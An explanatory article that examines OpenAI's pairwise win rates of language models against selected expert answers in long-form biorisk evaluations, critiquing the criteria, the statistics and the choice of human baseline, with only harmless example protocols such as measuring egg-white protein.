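# Pairwise win rates against verified expert answers in long-form biorisk evaluations

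## The questions and the human studies behind the comparison

AI developers have used pairwise win rates against verified expert answers to judge how much a language model knows about making biological weapons. An evaluator with a PhD in biology reads the model's answer and a vetted human expert's answer to the same question, then picks the better one. The win rate is the share of these comparisons that the model's answer wins. OpenAI published such win rates between September 2024 and January 2025 in its safety reports on o1-preview, o1-mini, o1 and o3-mini, and the first of those reports also included them for an older model, GPT-4o. Long-form biorisk questions are open questions about a step in making a biological threat, and they require a written plan or laboratory protocol rather than a multiple-choice answer. A harmless example of the same form would be a request for a full procedure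 for growing baker's yeast in liquid culture, including the equipment, the quantities and the points where the work tends to go wrong.

Developers test for this knowledge because a model that can guide a student through an ordinary laboratory protocol might also guide someone with bad intentions through a dangerous one. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), which reports a human study with GPT-4, separates the worry that models widen access to information about known threats from the worry that they help people devise new ones. OpenAI tested access first, as the more immediate of the two. Batalis (2024) points out in *Anticipating Biological Risk* that much of what a chatbot offers on the subject is already available, since scientists publish detailed methods so that others can repeat their work. The relevant measure is therefore uplift,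 meaning how much better people do at a task with a model than with existing resources alone.

Developers report these tests in system cards, the documents they publish with a model to describe its safety testing. The tests also inform formal commitments. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) explains that the leading companies promised under the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments to set thresholds for severe risks, and that laws such as the EU AI Act and California's SB-53 increasingly require such safety frameworks.

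### What Medium and High meant in 2024

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set the thresholds that applied to o1-preview and its sibling models. It applied four levels, Low, Medium, High and Critical, separately to several categories of risk, including CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats). A Low model was about as useful as a textbook or a search engine. A Medium model gave experts meaningfully better help in creating a known threat. A model reached High if it gave that kind of help to anyone with basic training in a relevant field (OpenAI's example was an introductory undergraduate biology course) or if it enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat. Critical covered, among other things, help that would let anyone at all create a known threat.

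The main difference between Medium and High was who got the help. OpenAI reasoned that better assistance to experts adds limited risk, because experts already have most of the knowledge and a professional reputation. It thought that enabling people with one biology course to do the work would greatly increase access. OpenAI's rules allowed it to release a model rated Medium after safety measures were applied, but not one rated High.

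GPT-4o, released earlier in 2024, had a biology rating of Low. In September, OpenAI (2024) rated o1-preview and o1-mini Medium in their system card because the models could help experts with the operational planning of reproducing a known threat. It judged that they did not enable non-experts, who would still lack hands-on laboratory skill. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, decided the rating as a whole, and win rates were one of several pieces of evidence behind it. Neither level's definition mentions beating an expert's written answer, so a win rate could bear on the rating only indirectly.

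These levels have since changed. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently minimised the model's risks. High now means "meaningful counterfactual assistance", as quoted by Anterola and colleagues, to novices creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that it met this definition. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the company's July 2026 family the same way. The Medium ratings from 2024 describe much weaker models than those now in use.

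### The five stages and the secret questions

OpenAI divides the path from an idea to an attack into five stages, and the long-form biorisk questions cover all of them. Batalis gives a non-technical account of much the same path under slightly different headings. In those general terms, the stages are roughly these:

- Ideation: deciding to pursue a biological weapon, and settling on a type and a target.
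- Acquisition: obtaining equipment, laboratory supplies and biological materials.
- Magnification: producing the agent in quantity.
- Formulation: preparing the agent for use as a weapon.
- Release: bringing the agent into contact with people.

Ideation involves planning, while the other four stages involve physical work. A written question can only test what somebody knows about that work. Anterola and colleagues adapted OpenAI's stages into a six-step list, and they observe that existing tests concentrate on the steps where the barrier is information. For the later steps, where the barriers are physical or involve tacit knowledge (know-how picked up at the bench), they found no agreed way to test an AI model.

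Biosecurity specialists at Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous agents in national security work, wrote the tasks and grading rubrics for the GPT-4 study. OpenAI then worked with the firm to design the questions and rubrics for its later system cards. Each rubric is a fixed list of the content a good answer must contain. OpenAI keeps the tasks and rubrics secret because they are an information hazard, meaning knowledge that could do harm simply by spreading. That is a good reason, but it means outsiders cannot check whether the questions are difficult or whether the rubrics reward the right things.

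### The GPT-4 study of January 2024

The method grew out of an experiment in which OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each cohort to use the internet alone and half to use the internet and GPT-4, making four groups of 25. Each participant attempted five tasks, one per stage, in random order and under supervision. Participants had five hours and typically needed about three. Each task concerned a different process and a different agent, so that nobody could combine the answers into a single recipe.

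A virologist from Gryphon scored the answers on a ten-point scale without knowing which participants had used the model. A second outside expert confirmed the scores, and an autograder (a language model that applies a rubric) checked them again. Accuracy meant including all the key steps, and completeness meant also including the details needed to carry them out.

With GPT-4, mean accuracy rose by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. Mean completeness rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI suspected that some of the gain in completeness arose because models produce long answers, while people searching the web do not always write down everything they find. It saw no clear benefit in originality, time taken or how hard participants found the tasks. None of the differences was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift".

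Critics objected to OpenAI's statistics. The company had run a separate test for every combination of metric, task and cohort and applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance threshold by the number of tests. Five metrics, five tasks and two cohorts make fifty tests, so if the correction covered all of them, a threshold of 0.05 fell to 0.001. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had looked only at total accuracy, with no correction. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called the correction "needless and inappropriate" and added that a study with 25 people in each condition could not show that the model made no difference. Walsh (2024) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the same differences in score might well have been significant with more participants.

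The critics seem right, at least given the study's purpose. A Bonferroni correction reduces the risk of false alarms, but OpenAI wanted a tripwire, and wrote that in this setting a missed danger may be far worse than a false alarm. It also acknowledged that with 100 participants it could detect only very large effects. The 0.88 is best read as weak evidence that GPT-4 helped experts, and certainly not as evidence that it gave them no help.

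A larger sample would not settle whether such a gain would matter. Only a score of 10 meant that a task was completed successfully, so OpenAI took 8 as a level of concern and counted how many people reached it. On almost every task, more people reached 8 with the model, though again the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI said it did not know how large a gain would be dangerous.

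The gap between the two accuracy figures, 0.88 for experts and 0.25 for students, mixes the effect of expertise with the effect of a less restricted model, so it does not show that experts get more out of a model than students do. The experts used a research-only version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. A simple text search found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations and about 1% of the experts'.

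The study used only one task per stage, which is a weak basis for a claim about the stage as a whole. Walsh also raised a related objection, that the study tested only one threat scenario, but this is not quite accurate because the five tasks concerned different agents.

### The GPT-4o study of August 2024

OpenAI repeated the exercise for its next major model and summarised it in the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024). Experts and novices again answered questions covering the same five stages, this time with help from the internet, GPT-4o, or a research-only GPT-4o trained to respond without refusing. OpenAI rated GPT-4o Low for biological threats. It published the pass rates as a chart and gave no participant numbers in its discussion of the biology results, so readers cannot tell how much of the variation between groups is noise.

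The study's lasting contribution was a set of answers from its internet-only expert group, who wrote them as a baseline for GPT-4o. A month later, OpenAI used the group's best-scoring responses as the human answers in head-to-head comparisons with o1-preview and o1-mini.

This changed what the test measured. Both human studies tested whether people do better when they have a model. In a head-to-head comparison, the model answers alone, and an evaluator compares its answer with one that a person wrote earlier. Nobody uses the model, although OpenAI had argued in January 2024 that a full understanding of access to information requires human participants, because a person can rephrase a question, catch a mistake and follow up.

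The main advantage of reusing stored expert answers is that a developer doesn't have to recruit a new expert group for every model. OpenAI had found human studies expensive, and Walsh notes that it paid its experts $100 an hour. Each new study also teaches another group of people something about biological weapons, which was one of OpenAI's reasons for keeping the GPT-4 study small. Evaluators still have to read the material when stored answers are reused.

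The choice of people for a baseline can matter a great deal. Walsh describes a similar experiment at the RAND Corporation, in which small teams planned a biological attack on paper with or without a chatbot. Partway through, RAND added a team with long experience of language models, which scored almost twice as high as the corresponding teams. The researchers took this as a sign that a team's make-up explained more of the variation than access to a model did.

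### Models before and after safety training

The research-only versions of GPT-4 and GPT-4o served the same purpose as what OpenAI calls "pre-mitigation" models in the o1-preview system card. Pre-mitigation models are research versions that went through a different final phase of training and lack the released product's additional safety training. Post-mitigation models have had that training and refuse many dangerous requests.

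Capability tests use pre-mitigation models because a refusal doesn't show what a model knows. An evaluator choosing between an expert's protocol and a refusal will pick the expert's every time, so the win rate ends up measuring how often the model refuses. OpenAI ran comparisons with both pre- and post-mitigation models but published overall win rates only for the pre-mitigation ones, because the post-mitigation models consistently refused on certain stages.

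Security is another reason, because refusals can fail. In the same card, OpenAI reported that o1-preview withstood one set of automated jailbreaks (prompts built to defeat safety training) 44% of the time, and o1-mini 15%. Someone who stole a model could also get around its safeguards. OpenAI's framework therefore called for tests of the "worst known case", including versions fine-tuned for the misuse in question. The pre-mitigation rating guided how heavily the company had to guard a model, and the post-mitigation rating determined whether it could release the model. The two ratings were the same for o1-preview and o1-mini because the Safety Advisory Group chose to err on the side of caution.

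A pre-mitigation model differs from the public model in more than how often it refuses. When OpenAI reviewed a sample of conversations from the GPT-4 study, it noticed that the research-only version wrote longer lists (18 items against 10 in one example), gave more numbers and cited sources more readily, though some of the sources did not exist. A win rate for a pre-mitigation model therefore estimates what the underlying system can do without mitigations, and ordinary users may get answers in a different style as well as more refusals.

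For the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI continued the practice under another name, running long-form questions from the same five stages on "helpful-only" variants of its open-weight models. It had no such variants of the Chinese models Kimi K2, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek R1, so it used jailbreak prompts on those.

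## How the head-to-head comparison works and what it found

OpenAI described its head-to-head comparisons in almost the same words in three system cards, from September 2024, December 2024 and January 2025. Each description is only a few paragraphs long and omits some details, but the main steps are clear enough. Luca Righetti, who worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, complained in *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* that details of the long-form questions are scattered across several sources.

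### One comparison, step by step

An invented question with the same form as the secret ones would ask for a complete procedure for measuring the protein in egg white.

The model writes its answer without human help. OpenAI takes an expert's answer to the same question, chosen at random from the three that scored highest in its earlier GPT-4o study, and formats it "to control for stylistic differences". The evaluator reads both answers and judges which is more accurate, which is easier to understand, and which procedure is easier to carry out. OpenAI reported a win rate for each of the three judgements and did not combine them into an overall score.

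OpenAI doesn't explain what the formatting involved. The expert answers probably needed some, because a person writing under time pressure may write "dilute, add dye, read" where a model produces headings and numbered steps. Numbering the expert's steps would be harmless, but expanding the shorthand into full sentences would be more of a problem. One of the judgements is about which answer is easier to understand, so whoever rewrote the expert's prose would partly determine the result. OpenAI's wording suggests that it formatted only the expert answers.

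In September, 44 evaluators made 5,575 comparisons, an average of about 127 each. OpenAI hasn't published the number of questions. If there was one per stage, as in the GPT-4 study, the test used only 15 expert answers, and an average evaluator would have seen each of them about eight times. Recognising an answer as the human one could bias an evaluator's judgment. OpenAI also doesn't say whether it hid which answer came from the model, although it took that kind of precaution with the graders in the GPT-4 study.

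### Accuracy, understanding and ease of execution

OpenAI illustrated each criterion with a short question introduced by "e.g.", so the evaluators' actual instructions may have been longer.

Evaluators judge accuracy by deciding "which response more accurately addresses the question", so the judgement is relative. If both protocols contain a fatal error, one of them can still win, so a high win rate on accuracy doesn't establish that the model's protocols would work. In the GPT-4 study, OpenAI scored accuracy strictly. Participants who missed a preliminary step got no points for more advanced steps in that part of the task, because the early failure would have prevented later ones from succeeding. An evaluator in a head-to-head comparison can overlook a missing early step if the rest of the answer is good.

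The evaluator also has to know enough to spot the error. The main grader in the GPT-4 study had a rubric and over ten years' experience assessing scientific threats. OpenAI describes the judges of the head-to-head comparisons only as biology experts with PhDs, and doesn't mention giving them a rubric. Most biologists have never worked with dangerous agents, and someone who can't check a specific claim may give credit for its being specific. This is a real possibility with these models, since outside testers found o1-preview more convincing than GPT-4o in certain domains because of its more detailed answers. OpenAI warned that people might rely more on false statements as a result.

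The understanding criterion is "which answer is easier to understand", presumably for the evaluator. A biologist with a PhD knows terms like "serial dilution" and "absorbance", so an answer could win on this criterion and still confuse a student. OpenAI's threshold for High risk concerned people with one university biology course, and an answer's clarity to a specialist is weak evidence that they would understand it.

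Ease of execution means "which procedure is easier to execute in a lab setting". This criterion suits the four physical stages better than ideation, which involves no laboratory procedure. OpenAI said that the test covers questions about wet lab tasks (hands-on work with liquids, chemicals and living material) and that the win rates combine the stages, but it did not specify whether ideation was included.

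The egg-white question shows how an answer can meet one criterion and fail another. A common method for measuring protein uses a dye that turns blue when it binds to protein. The experimenter measures how blue the sample turns and compares it with reference samples of known protein content. Egg white contains far more protein than this method can measure, so the experimenter has to dilute it a hundredfold or more first.

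Suppose the expert covers the dilution, six reference samples, a blank, duplicate tubes and the final calculation in two dense paragraphs. The model's answer has five short steps in plain English, including one to add the egg white straight to the dye. The expert wins on accuracy because the model's procedure gives a useless reading, but the model probably wins on understanding.

### Easier to carry out, or just incomplete

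The model's procedure is easier to execute in the literal sense, because it takes ten minutes and a handful of tubes, but it doesn't measure anything. If the evaluator asks which procedure a person could more easily carry out successfully, the expert's wins. OpenAI used both wordings. Its text refers to "ease of execution", while the September chart is titled "Ease of Successful Execution in Wet Lab". Adding "successful" reverses the result in this example, and OpenAI doesn't specify which wording the evaluators saw.

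Even evaluators who considered whether a protocol would succeed could misjudge it, because they only read the protocols and didn't try them. Experienced biologists know that egg white needs diluting and may mentally fill in that step without noticing it is missing, so the short protocol looks both easy and workable to them. A beginner who followed it exactly would fail and might not know why. Expert judgements of ease are therefore least reliable for incomplete answers.

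Brevity can also make a protocol harder to use. "Dilute the sample appropriately" is correct and shorter than "Mix 5 microlitres of egg white with 995 microlitres of water", but it leaves the reader to work out the amounts. Some answers deserve to win on ease because they use a simpler method that works just as well, such as using ready-made reference samples from a supplier instead of starting by weighing out protein powder. A win on ease could reflect a better method, more explicit instructions or a missing step, and the win rate doesn't distinguish between them.

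The GPT-4 study scored completeness separately, but none of the three new criteria replaced that score. An evaluator who notices a gap might count it against accuracy, ease, both or neither. In another part of the September testing, outside scientists who used the o1 models for ordinary scientific tasks found that hazardous steps lacked safety information, including warnings about explosion. Leaving out a precaution makes a procedure shorter and makes it look easier. Those tasks were different, so the finding doesn't prove that answers in the head-to-head comparisons had similar gaps, but it is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

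A fourth question, on whether each procedure would work as written, would have helped. OpenAI could then have reported ease only for the pairs in which both procedures were judged to work.

### The published win rates

The table lists every overall win rate that OpenAI reported as a number, plus the result it described in words for o3-mini. All of them are for pre-mitigation models. In September, OpenAI labelled the older model "GPT-4o" in its chart but "GPT-4o (pre-mitigation)" in the text, so that row most likely refers to a research version too.

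| Model | Published | Accuracy | Understanding | Ease of execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | September 2024 | 51.5% | 61.2% | 54.1% |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 67.4% | 50.6% | 79.6% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 72.4% | 69.5% | 74.3% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 75% | 69% | 80% |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | better than o1 | better than o1 | better than o1 |

A win rate of 50% means that evaluators preferred the model's answer as often as the expert's. GPT-4o was close to 50% on accuracy and ease. o1-preview won nearly three in four comparisons on both criteria, about 20 percentage points more than GPT-4o. Its gain on understanding was only about 8 points, so most of the improvement was in accuracy and ease rather than in clearer prose.

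OpenAI's written summary of these figures is a bit loose. It described GPT-4o as "competitive" with the experts on all three criteria, and used the same word for o1-mini's 50.6% on understanding. But GPT-4o's 61.2% on understanding is well above parity and closer to o1-mini's 67.4% on accuracy, which OpenAI described as outperforming the experts. OpenAI did not say what win rate separates the two descriptions. The charts can also mislead because their vertical axis starts at 40%, which makes GPT-4o's bar for accuracy only about a third as tall as o1-preview's, although their win rates are 51.5% and 72.4%.

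The 5,575 comparisons cover five model versions: GPT-4o, and the pre- and post-mitigation versions of o1-mini and o1-preview. If they were split equally, each version would have 1,115. About two-fifths of the comparisons would then involve post-mitigation models, whose overall results OpenAI withheld, and the published figures would be based on the remaining 3,300 or so. OpenAI gave neither the actual split nor any error margins.

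Each win rate also combines results from several stages, which can hide large differences between them. With five equally weighted stages, o1-preview's 72.4% on accuracy could mean that it won about 72% of comparisons at every stage, or that it won 90% at four stages and 2% at the other. These results would have very different implications for risk, because someone carrying out an attack has to get through every stage. OpenAI published no breakdown by stage for this test.

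Righetti also raised the problem that most of the scores in the September card came from a near-final o1-preview that was still in training. The effect on the win rates is hard to judge because they come from the pre-mitigation version. The difference did matter on ProtocolQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about fixing faulty laboratory protocols, where the near-final o1-preview with safety training scored 73.1% and the final one scored 81%. OpenAI gave no updated win rates for the head-to-head comparisons.

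### o1-mini's uneven results

o1-mini, a smaller and faster model that OpenAI described as particularly good at coding, had the highest win rate of the September models on ease and the lowest on understanding. The 29-point gap between the two is by far the largest for any model in the table.

The gap between o1-mini's win rates shows that the evaluators judged the three criteria separately at least some of the time. If they had formed one overall impression of each answer and repeated it for every criterion, a model's three win rates would be nearly equal. The win rates for o1-preview are nearly equal, so they don't show whether the evaluators kept the criteria apart.

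A little arithmetic shows how often ease and accuracy must have pointed in different directions. Set ties aside, so that each win rate is simply a share of comparisons. Let *E* be the share that o1-mini won on ease and *A* the share that it won on accuracy. Even if it won on ease every time it won on accuracy, the remaining ease wins must have come from comparisons that it lost on accuracy:

share won on ease but lost on accuracy ≥ *E* − *A* = 79.6% − 67.4% = 12.2%

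In at least 12.2% of comparisons, or about one in eight, an evaluator judged o1-mini's procedure easier to carry out but less accurate than the expert's. o1-mini lost on accuracy in 32.6% of comparisons, so it won on ease in at least 37% of those losses (12.2 divided by 32.6), and possibly in all of them. For o1-preview, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 7%, so its results don't show that the share was similarly large.

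An obvious possible explanation in these cases is a missing step. A protocol that skips diluting the egg white would be easier to carry out but less accurate. The understanding score fits this explanation less well. Answers that leave things out are usually short, and short answers tend to be easy to follow. If omission were the main reason o1-mini did well on ease, we would expect it to do well on understanding too, but there it only matched the experts, while GPT-4o scored about ten points higher.

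Another possibility is that o1-mini wrote bare instructions. "Add 5 ml, wait ten minutes, read at 595 nanometres" is convenient at the bench but doesn't explain what the steps are for. That would account for both ends of the pattern. o1-mini might also have chosen simpler methods than the experts did. Outsiders can't decide between these explanations without seeing the answers. OpenAI could test the omission theory without revealing anything hazardous by publishing how often the answers that won on ease lacked a step that the rubric required.

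o1-mini's results on other tests suggest that its success on ease didn't come from superior knowledge of laboratory work. On ProtocolQA, its pre-mitigation version scored 63.9% and o1-preview's scored 74.5%. So o1-mini was worse at repairing protocols than o1-preview, although it had the better win rate for writing ones that looked easy to carry out.

o1-mini's win rate on accuracy is also a little surprising, given its score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. It answered 7% correctly and GPT-4o answered 38%, yet its accuracy win rate against the experts was 16 points higher than GPT-4o's. Many SimpleQA questions have nothing to do with biology, and reasoning may help more with a protocol than with trivia. The evaluators may also have rewarded answers that seemed well reasoned, whether or not the details were right.

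### o1 and the December discrepancy

For the December card, OpenAI reported "thousands of comparisons" from 46 evaluators across seven model versions, the earlier five plus two versions of o1. It probably added new judgements to the September pool, since there were only two more evaluators and the older versions were all still included. o1's win rates were 75% on accuracy, 69% on understanding and 80% on ease. Compared with o1-preview's rates in September, these were about 3 points higher on accuracy and about 6 points higher on ease, with no real change on understanding. The large jump had come earlier, between GPT-4o and the first o1 models.

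OpenAI concluded that o1 performed similarly to o1-preview and o1-mini, "especially on accuracy and understanding". That is a fair description of o1 and o1-preview, but the September figures contradict it for o1-mini. o1's 69% on understanding is 18 points above o1-mini's 50.6%, the largest difference between them on any criterion. They are 8 points apart on accuracy and almost identical on ease, the one criterion OpenAI did not emphasize. If each version got a roughly equal share of the comparisons, an 18-point difference is far too large to be due to chance.

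One explanation is that o1-mini's figure had changed by December. OpenAI revised some older results between the two cards. It attributed differences in the hacking tests to an updated method, and those in the persuasion tests to a newer version of GPT-4o and the final version of o1-preview. But a large change in o1-mini's understanding score would have required very different judgements from those in September. If OpenAI had doubled the number of o1-mini comparisons and kept the old ones, the new half would have needed a win rate of about 79% to raise the average to 65%. The figure could have changed more easily if OpenAI had used a new set of answers or discarded the September judgements.

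The other explanation is that someone carelessly wrote the sentence with o1-preview in mind and added o1-mini for completeness. This seems more likely, because the sentence fits o1-preview well and o1-mini badly, and OpenAI mentions no correction in its written discussion. The December chart plots the pre-mitigation models together, so any revised value should appear in o1-mini's bar for understanding. In any case, the word "similarly" is not a good enough reason to replace the published 50.6% with something near 69%.

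### o3-mini

The last of these results came in January 2025, when OpenAI (2025) again reported thousands of comparisons from 46 evaluators, now across nine model versions. It wrote that pre-mitigation o3-mini outperformed both o1 and the expert baseline on all three criteria, but gave no percentages in the text. If o1's December figures still held, o3-mini won more than 75% of comparisons on accuracy, more than 69% on understanding and more than 80% on ease. They may not have held exactly, because OpenAI noted in the same card that figures for models already in use, such as GPT-4o and o1-mini, might differ slightly from those published at launch.

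o3-mini helps a little with the puzzle about o1-mini. OpenAI described it, too, as a faster model that is particularly effective at coding. Since it did better than o1 on understanding, a small, fast model built for that purpose doesn't have to write answers that are hard to follow. Something more specific to o1-mini must have held down its score.

OpenAI compared every model's answers with human experts' answers, and o3-mini outperformed o1 in the sense that it beat the experts more often. The test didn't compare the two models' answers with each other, so evaluators wouldn't necessarily prefer o3-mini's. Suppose one model writes a superb protocol three times out of four and a hopeless one the rest of the time, while another always writes a good one. The erratic model beats the experts in 75% of comparisons. The steady model might beat them in 90% and still lose to the erratic model in 75%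 of direct comparisons.

OpenAI compared models directly in other tests. Its September persuasion tests showed people two models' messages side by side, and for the o3-mini card it had testers judge the safety of answers from GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini to the same request. In biology, it compared models' answers only with human answers. The list of biology tests in *Deep research*, a system card from February 2025, no longer includes expert comparisons.

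## What counts as a verified expert answer

OpenAI chose the human answers in these comparisons for their scores, so they were better than a typical expert's. According to the *o1 system card*, OpenAI picked each one at random from the three best answers to that question by experts in the GPT-4o study who had only internet access.

OpenAI doesn't define "verified". It most likely means that a grader had scored the answer against the rubric, since OpenAI needed scores to rank the answers. It doesn't necessarily mean that the procedure in the answer works, and OpenAI doesn't mention testing any. OpenAI also doesn't say which score it used for the ranking. The GPT-4 study had separate scores for accuracy, completeness and innovation.

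### Four kinds of expert baseline

Suppose that ten biologists each write a procedure for measuring the protein in egg white. A claim that a model "beats the experts" could then refer to any of these:

- A typical expert: the model's procedure is better than the fifth or sixth best of the ten.
- A top expert: it is better than the best two or three.
- A consensus of experts: it is better than what the ten would produce by pooling their knowledge, so that one person's forgotten dilution gets corrected by the others.
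- An ideal reference answer: it is as good as a procedure that a protein chemist wrote with plenty of time and checked at the bench.

OpenAI has used four different standards in its biology tests, and the choice of standard can reverse the conclusion. One of its multiple-choice tests covers tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, with questions meant to be obscure to anyone who hasn't done the work. OpenAI reported a median expert score of 57% and a consensus score of 80%. A month later, OpenAI's *o3 mini system card* gave the 80th-percentile expert's score as 63%. The pre-mitigation o3-mini scored 68%, above both the median and 80th-percentile experts but well below the consensus. For a set of 50 open-ended questions on similar material, OpenAI graded models against an "ideal completion" instead.

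The meaning of "expert" also varies. OpenAI compared its models with a published "average expert baseline" of 38.4% on BioLP-Bench, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. In a comment under *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, the benchmark's author explained that he had used graduate students as the experts because he couldn't afford more senior scientists.

The head-to-head comparisons use an unusually demanding top-expert baseline, made up of the three best answers to each question. Different people may have written the top three answers to different questions. A biologist who wrote an excellent answer about growing cultures might have written a poor one about purchasing equipment, and only the excellent one would be in the test. It's possible that no single expert in the study could have matched the baseline on every question.

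### What the selection does to a 50% win rate

Some simple arithmetic shows how much the selection could matter. Suppose that *n* experts have answered a question and a model writes one more answer. Assume that the model's answers vary in quality exactly as the experts' do, and that evaluators always recognise the better answer. If we rank all *n* + 1 answers, the model's is equally likely to be in any position. It beats the *k*-th best expert answer if it lands in one of the top *k* positions, so:

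probability of beating the *k*-th best of *n* = *k* / (*n* + 1)

OpenAI picked at random among the best, second-best and third-best answers, so the expected win rate is the average of three such probabilities:

(1 + 2 + 3) / 3 × 1 / (*n* + 1) = 2 / (*n* + 1)

That comes to 18% with 10 experts and 8% with 25. With only three experts there would be no selection, and the formula gives 50%, as expected. The internet-only expert group in the January 2024 study had 25 members, but the size of the GPT-4o study's group is unknown.

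The case of *k* = 1 is well known from work on language models, where developers often generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the best of *n* answers beats a fresh one from the same model at most *n* / (*n* + 1) of the time. With 25 answers, selection alone can therefore produce a win rate of up to 96%.

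Under these assumptions, a model that is only as good as the experts would lose badly, and a model with a 50% win rate would be much better than a typical expert. To estimate how much better, suppose the model's answers are all equally good. Its chance of beating the *k*-th best expert answer is then the chance that fewer than *k* of the *n* experts wrote something better. Averaged over the top three answers, this gives a 50% win rate when the model is at about the 84th percentile of experts for *n* = 10, and at about the 94th for *n* = 25. On this reading, even GPT-4o's 51.5% on accuracy would put it far above the typical biologist in the study.

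OpenAI avoided this complication in its persuasion tests. It calculated how often a randomly selected model reply to a Reddit post was rated higher than a randomly selected human reply. Because the human replies were chosen at random, that probability can be read roughly as a percentile, and OpenAI placed GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini within the top 80–90th percentile of humans. If it had used random expert answers in the biology comparisons, readers could have interpreted o1-preview's 72.4% on accuracy in the same way.

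### Allowing for errors and luck

Neither assumption behind the 8% and 18% is realistic. Evaluators make mistakes, and mistakes pull every win rate towards 50%. If an evaluator picks the worse answer with probability *e*, whichever answer that is, then:

observed win rate = *e* + (1 − 2*e*) × true win rate

With *e* = 25%, a true win rate of 8% becomes an observed 29%. The published results suggest that the error rate on accuracy was no higher than this, at least for o1. Its win rate was 75%, so if its answers had been better every time, evaluators would have been wrong in 25% of comparisons. They may have made more mistakes with GPT-4o, because close pairs are harder to judge.

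Luck in the original scoring also weakens the selection. The three top-scoring answers ranked highest partly because they were good and partly because the grader happened to be generous, so they would probably score a little lower if someone graded them again. The table gives the expected win rate for a model whose answers vary in quality just as the experts' do. The rows with luck assume that half the variation in scores comes from real differences in quality and half from chance, and that both follow a bell curve.

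| Assumption | 10 experts | 25 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect scoring and perfect judging | 18% | 8% |
| Half of the variation in scores is luck | 28% | 19% |
| Evaluators are wrong a quarter of the time | 34% | 29% |
| Both | 39% | 34% |

Half is probably too pessimistic if OpenAI checked the GPT-4o study's scores as carefully as those in the GPT-4 study. But even with both corrections, the expected win rate stays below 40%. Random error can bring a weak model's win rate close to 50% but not past it. GPT-4o's accuracy win rate is hard to explain unless the evaluators were biased towards its answers or it wrote better answers than the typical expert in the group.

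A more serious problem for this argument is that the graders and the evaluators may have valued different things. Selecting answers by score makes the baseline harder to beat only to the extent that high scores predict what evaluators prefer. They presumably do for accuracy, but they may not for understanding, because a rubric that rewards key steps doesn't reward clear writing. If scores were unrelated to clarity, a typical expert's answer would win half of its comparisons on understanding even against the top three. A 50% win rate is therefore probably a higher standard on accuracy than on understanding, with ease of execution perhaps in between.

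### The conditions under which the experts wrote

The opposite objection is that the human answers were too weak, because study conditions may have kept even the best of them well below what an expert could do. OpenAI published very little about the GPT-4o study, so the January 2024 study is the best available guide to those conditions.

| | January 2024 study | GPT-4o study |
|---|---|---|
| Experts using only the internet | 25 | Unpublished |
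| Qualifications | PhD in biology and professional laboratory experience | "Experts" |
| Time allowed | Five hours for five tasks | Unpublished |
| Time used per task | 20–30 minutes on average | Unpublished |
| Pay | $100 an hour, according to Walsh | Unpublished |
| Generative AI | Banned, with a proctor watching | Unpublished |

In *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, Righetti used a separate OpenAI post to estimate 25 to 40 minutes per question for the later test, which suggests that the conditions were similar.

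Half an hour is very little time for a full laboratory protocol. OpenAI listed the time limit among the study's weaknesses, since a real attacker would have no such deadline. But the limit can't have been the main constraint, because only 2 of the 100 participants failed to finish and the median expert had almost two hours to spare. Most people apparently stopped because they thought their answers were good enough. OpenAI mentions no bonus for better answers, and an hourly rate gives participants little reason to add more detail.

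Experts also leave out things they know well. A biochemist writing up the egg-white procedure might write "dilute and mix" without adding that egg white froths when shaken and that bubbles spoil the reading. The biochemist would do it correctly at the bench, but the evaluator only has the text. OpenAI noted in January 2024 that people tend to write down less than they have found. They leave out even details they think are important. An expert's written answer is therefore a poor measure of what the expert knows.

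A PhD in biology doesn't make someone a specialist in the question. The five tasks were so varied that a participant could have had direct experience with one or two at most. The experts worked alone at a secure site and had to hand over their phones, so they couldn't call a colleague who knew more. They also had to be US citizens or permanent residents and pass a criminal background check. These precautions are sensible, but they shrank the pool of specialists OpenAI could recruit.

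The scores suggest that the answers fell short. Gryphon based its rubrics on gold-standard performance of each task, and OpenAI reported that very few participants scored 9 or 10 on anything except ideation. For the physical stages, even the three best internet-only answers to a question probably lacked something the rubric required. Righetti reads the chart from the GPT-4o study as showing that experts with the internet scored only 30–50%. If those are the shares of answers that passed, the three best answers to a question would normally have passed, but most of the group's answers would not have.

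### What general work on human baselines recommends

Weak human baselines are common in AI testing. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines and argued that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support claims about AI and human performance. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on image-understanding tests. Of these, 49 gave a human baseline, and only one mentioned a time limit for the people tested.

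*STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues including Righetti (2025), is a reporting standard that sets out what developers should publish about chemistry and biology benchmarks. It came out after all three of the system cards with win rates, so it would be unfair to blame OpenAI for not following it, but it is still a useful list of what a reader needs to know.

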